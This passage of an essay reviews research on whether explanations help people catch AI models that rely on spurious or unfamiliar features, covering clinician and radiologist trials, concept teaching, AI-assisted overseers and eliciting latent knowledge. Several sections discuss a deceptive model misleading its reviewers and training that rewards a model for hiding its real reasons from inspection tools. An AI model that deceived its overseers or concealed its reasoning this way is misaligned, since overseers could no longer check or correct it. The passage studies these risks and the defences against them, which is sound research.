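| Share of those where the model is right | 80% | 28% | 3% |

If the faint features fail, it becomes better to override the model. But the reviewer can't tell from a single disagreement which of the three columns applies. A reviewer who cares only about accuracy should defer unless there is at least about an even chance that the features have stopped working, or at least about a one in five chance that they have reversed. A rise in the rate of disagreement would give some warning, but the reviewer would need several hundred cases to reliably tell a rate of 18% from one of 13%.

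An explanation that revealed the scanner traces would resolve the dilemma, because the reviewer would then know that the model relied on them, even without being able to detect them by eye.

### Do explanations help people catch bad reasons?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with models they knew to be defective. They added a signal, such as a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes, to the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as defective if adding the same signal to other pictures made it switch to that class more than 85% of the time.

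They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants saw an attribution map, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, the training pictures that most influenced it, or no explanation. Participants who had not been warned about a false signal gave the defective model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds, so the explanations raised some doubt but did not lead people to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, only people who saw the concept scores rejected it, with a median rating of 2. These scores can test only for concepts that someone has already thought to name.

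In separate tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps highlighted a tag when the model relied on it, but tended to highlight it even when the model ignored it. The maps were unreliable for a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Of the signals tested, the blurred background was the most like a feature that people cannot see.

People can also miss a feature they would recognise immediately if it were pointed out. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the US bar exam and that everyone else will pass. It is 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everyone passes. They asked 83 people to predict the results of eight candidates with the model's help. Some also saw the model's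 accuracy, charts of the candidate's grades and profiles of similar candidates. This extra information was true but didn't reveal the model's rule.

The people who saw the most information followed the model in 82.6% of cases, compared with 69.5% for the others. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. Nobody fully identified what the model used, and only three people came close. The model relied on race and gender, which are very easy to recognise. The explanations showed both, but among many other features, as though the model used them all, and left out the statistics that would have revealed its reliance on those two.

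Clinicians did little better even when the explanation showed the bad reason. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians' accuracy was normally 73.0%. The biased model's advice lowered it by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

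Explanations seem to make people more willing to follow advice without making them much better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is not a significant change. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) finds a similar pattern in studies of clinicians, though experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did. A heat map showing what influenced a model may add little to its prediction. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a test in which a model's predictions raised 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy on brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heat map raised it only to 88.5%, which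 was not a significant gain.

Written explanations did better in one large experiment. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors.

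Their figures only partly support that conclusion. GPT-4's diagnoses were right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not, so the radiologists who saw its reasoning also got more accurate advice. The advantage remained after a statistical correction for this, but it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where every version of the advice was equally right or wrong. When the diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it about 30% of the time if they saw the step-by-step reasoning and between 25% and 31% of the time if they saw only the diagnosis. They were about as likely to follow the advice whether or not the explanation was correct.

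People could have recognised most of these bad reasons. Unfamiliar features would presumably be even harder to catch, so several researchers propose changing what the reviewer knows, who does the reviewing or how the model works.

### Teaching people the model's concepts

If reviewers cannot recognise a model's features, the model may be able to teach them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should hold long conversations in which it works out what a person knows and fits its explanations to that. Extending the study with grandmasters, they imagine a chess tutor that finds the limit of a player's understanding, introduces a new idea and designs puzzles to teach it. The tutor gives the idea an invented name, such as "super_chess_37", so that it and the player can discuss a concept that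 has no human word.

Teaching reviewers could narrow the gap in the earlier example. A reviewer who learned 50 of the 100 faint features, and combined them as precisely as the model does, would be right 89.0% of the time. No person could combine that many faint features so precisely by eye, so teaching will help most with a few strong unfamiliar features and least with hundreds of faint ones.

The more serious problem is that the teacher is also the system under review. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach needs a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour. They recommend inspecting the network directly where deception would be dangerous. They also suggest that researchers could test the teacher by altering parts of the network during the conversation and asking the model to explain what changed. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with evidence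 that the researchers control.

Even an honest tutor may persuade people more than it informs them. In He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, 306 people judged loan applications with advice from a model. Some could explore the reasons for its advice through a dashboard, and others by conversation. Both groups relied on the model too much, and using a language model to make the conversation more fluent made this worse. That language model did not teach in the way that Kim and colleagues propose, so a better tutor might avoid the problem. But people's sense of having understood would be a poor test of this, and Kim and colleagues want evidence from real tasks, such as whether developers find faults faster.

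### Giving the overseer an AI assistant

Hubinger suggested that interpretability might keep rising for an overseer helped by an AI that could examine far more of a network than any person could. The AI could, for example, use model diffing, a method that Olah's team was developing to find which concepts differ between two models. The overseer could then compare versions of a model throughout training and look only at what had changed.

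However, the assistant may accept the same bad features as the model, since separately trained networks may learn similar non-robust features. An assistant trained on data from the same hospital could examine the scanner traces, confirm that they predict disease, and approve them. Also, if the assistant reports only that the model's reasons are sound, the person is judging whether to trust the assistant rather than judging the reasons.

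An assistant that translates strange features into familiar ones would leave the judgement with the person. Some features are predictive but puzzling. For example, the word "problems" suggests a favourable product review, partly because people write "no problems" (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024, *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*). Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, tested whether language models can explain such words. They trained a simple classifier to detect fake reviews of Chicago hotels and gave language models the 30 words that most reliably predicted its answers. The language models produced nine possible patterns, including one that fake reviews tend to repeat place and brand names.

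Four language models detected fake reviews better when they had the patterns, though much information was lost. F1 combines the share of fakes a system catches with the share of its flagged reviews that are fake, and has a maximum of 1. The language models' F1 scores with the patterns were between 0.41 and 0.66, compared with 0.88 for the original classifier. On reviews from three other cities, a classifier that used only the patterns had a higher F1 than one that used only words (0.75 against 0.70), but a lower accuracy (71.7% against 74.0%). Using both gave the highest accuracy, 77.9%.

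In a study with 220 people, those who saw the patterns became better at spotting fake reviews than those who saw only the words. But in interviews with eight other people, most accepted the patterns that fitted their own ideas about fake reviews and rejected the others. Qu, Guo and Wang see this as a healthy form of trust. But judging patterns this way could also lead someone checking a model to reject the reasons that the model has discovered and people have not.

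### Eliciting what the model knows

A translation could also leave out the features and report only what the model has concluded from them. In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues called the problem of obtaining such conclusions "eliciting latent knowledge". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises the difficulty by contrasting two systems that answer questions about a model. A direct translator reports what the model represents, while a human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the evidence they can see.

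Training can easily favour the simulator. If reviewers in the earlier example mark each answer by the familiar feature, the simulator always matches them. The translator contradicts them in 13% of cases and loses marks each time, although it is usually right. If developers keep only the questions on which the reviewers are certainly correct, the two may give identical answers, in which case training would not favour the translator.

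*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a version of this. A training method that has no preference among robustly capable systems cannot guarantee an honest one, even if every judgement during training is correct. The proof does not rule out methods that usually work, and some evidence is encouraging. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites research showing that larger models are better at estimating whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find, without any labels, directions in a model's activity that track truth. It proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, with a signal showing which kind is judging. The model is then asked for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward.

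The proof also assumes that the developers and the system share a set of concepts and that every question refers clearly to one of them, so it does not cover cases where the model's reasons correspond to nothing in human language. An honest translator could still answer "Does this patient have the disease?", because people and the model both have that concept, but it might have no answer to "Why do you think so?".

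*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related objection to systems that describe a network's internal activity in words and then try to rebuild the activity from those words. The paper compares them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading its questioner's posture. The horse's right answers did not show how it reached them. A successful reconstruction may likewise show that the words identify the network's state without explaining how the network got there.

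### Training for legible features

Developers could instead make models rely on features that people recognise, as neural harmonisation and concept-based language models try to do. This can help when the training data contain a shortcut. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), models trained on both the answers and the reasons for them did better on clean test data than models trained in the ordinary way.

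How much a model would lose under a ban on unfamiliar features depends on how much the familiar ones can still add to its accuracy. Where they can add nothing more, the ban would exclude real knowledge as well as shortcuts.

Olah and his co-authors, whom Hubinger quotes, saw another danger when they proposed giving models feedback on their reasons. Training would reward a model for reasons that look right in inspection tools, even if its actual reasons were different. The model could keep using a forbidden feature in a form the tools miss, which would leave the tools less useful than before the training. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests out of training, as Fel and colleagues did when they checked their harmonised networks on measures not used in training.

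### Judging results instead

Another response is to stop asking for reasons. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that verifying a model's outputs is a more reliable basis for trust than explaining them, and cites the trial with 457 clinicians. The trial shows that explanations did not fix the problem, but it does not show that they made it worse.

Checking a model's diagnoses against later test results can expose a shortcut that nobody recognises. Among the first 50 patients at the second hospital, these tests should show about four wrong diagnoses if the faint features still work and about 12 if they are uninformative. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, and detecting it takes far fewer cases than tracking the rate of disagreement. But if the features have failed, about eight more patients will have received a wrong diagnosis by then.

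Testing in advance would spare those patients only if the test data lacked the false signals found in the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that training and test data often share these signals, so a model can pass its tests by using a shortcut. Data from other hospitals would help, but someone has to guess which differences between hospitals matter. Some outcomes are also never observed. For example, a bank that rejects an applicant does not learn whether that person would have repaid the loan.

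### Trusting experts without following their reasons

People already rely on experts whose reasons they cannot follow; few patients could say what a radiologist sees in a scan. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, some argue that clinicians, too, would rather have good information from a trustworthy source than fully understand how it was produced, provided that someone has shown it to be accurate. On this view, it is unfair to demand more explanation from a model than from a colleague.

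Another radiologist can judge a radiologist's reasons even when the patient cannot. Second opinions, professional examinations and inquiries after mistakes all depend on this. If a model relies on features that nobody recognises, nobody can judge its reasons in this way.

People trust some experts on results alone. A hatchery can employ someone to sex day-old chicks without knowing how they do it, because the chicks' sex soon becomes clear as they grow. A model could earn trust in the same way where errors do little harm and the correct answer is soon known. But its record is weak evidence of how it will perform in conditions it has not met, and its mistakes may be less varied than people's. A hundred radiologists who move to new hospitals will tend to make different mistakes, and some may notice those of others, whereas copies of one model will all use the same shortcut and will all fail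 if it doesn't work with a new scanner.
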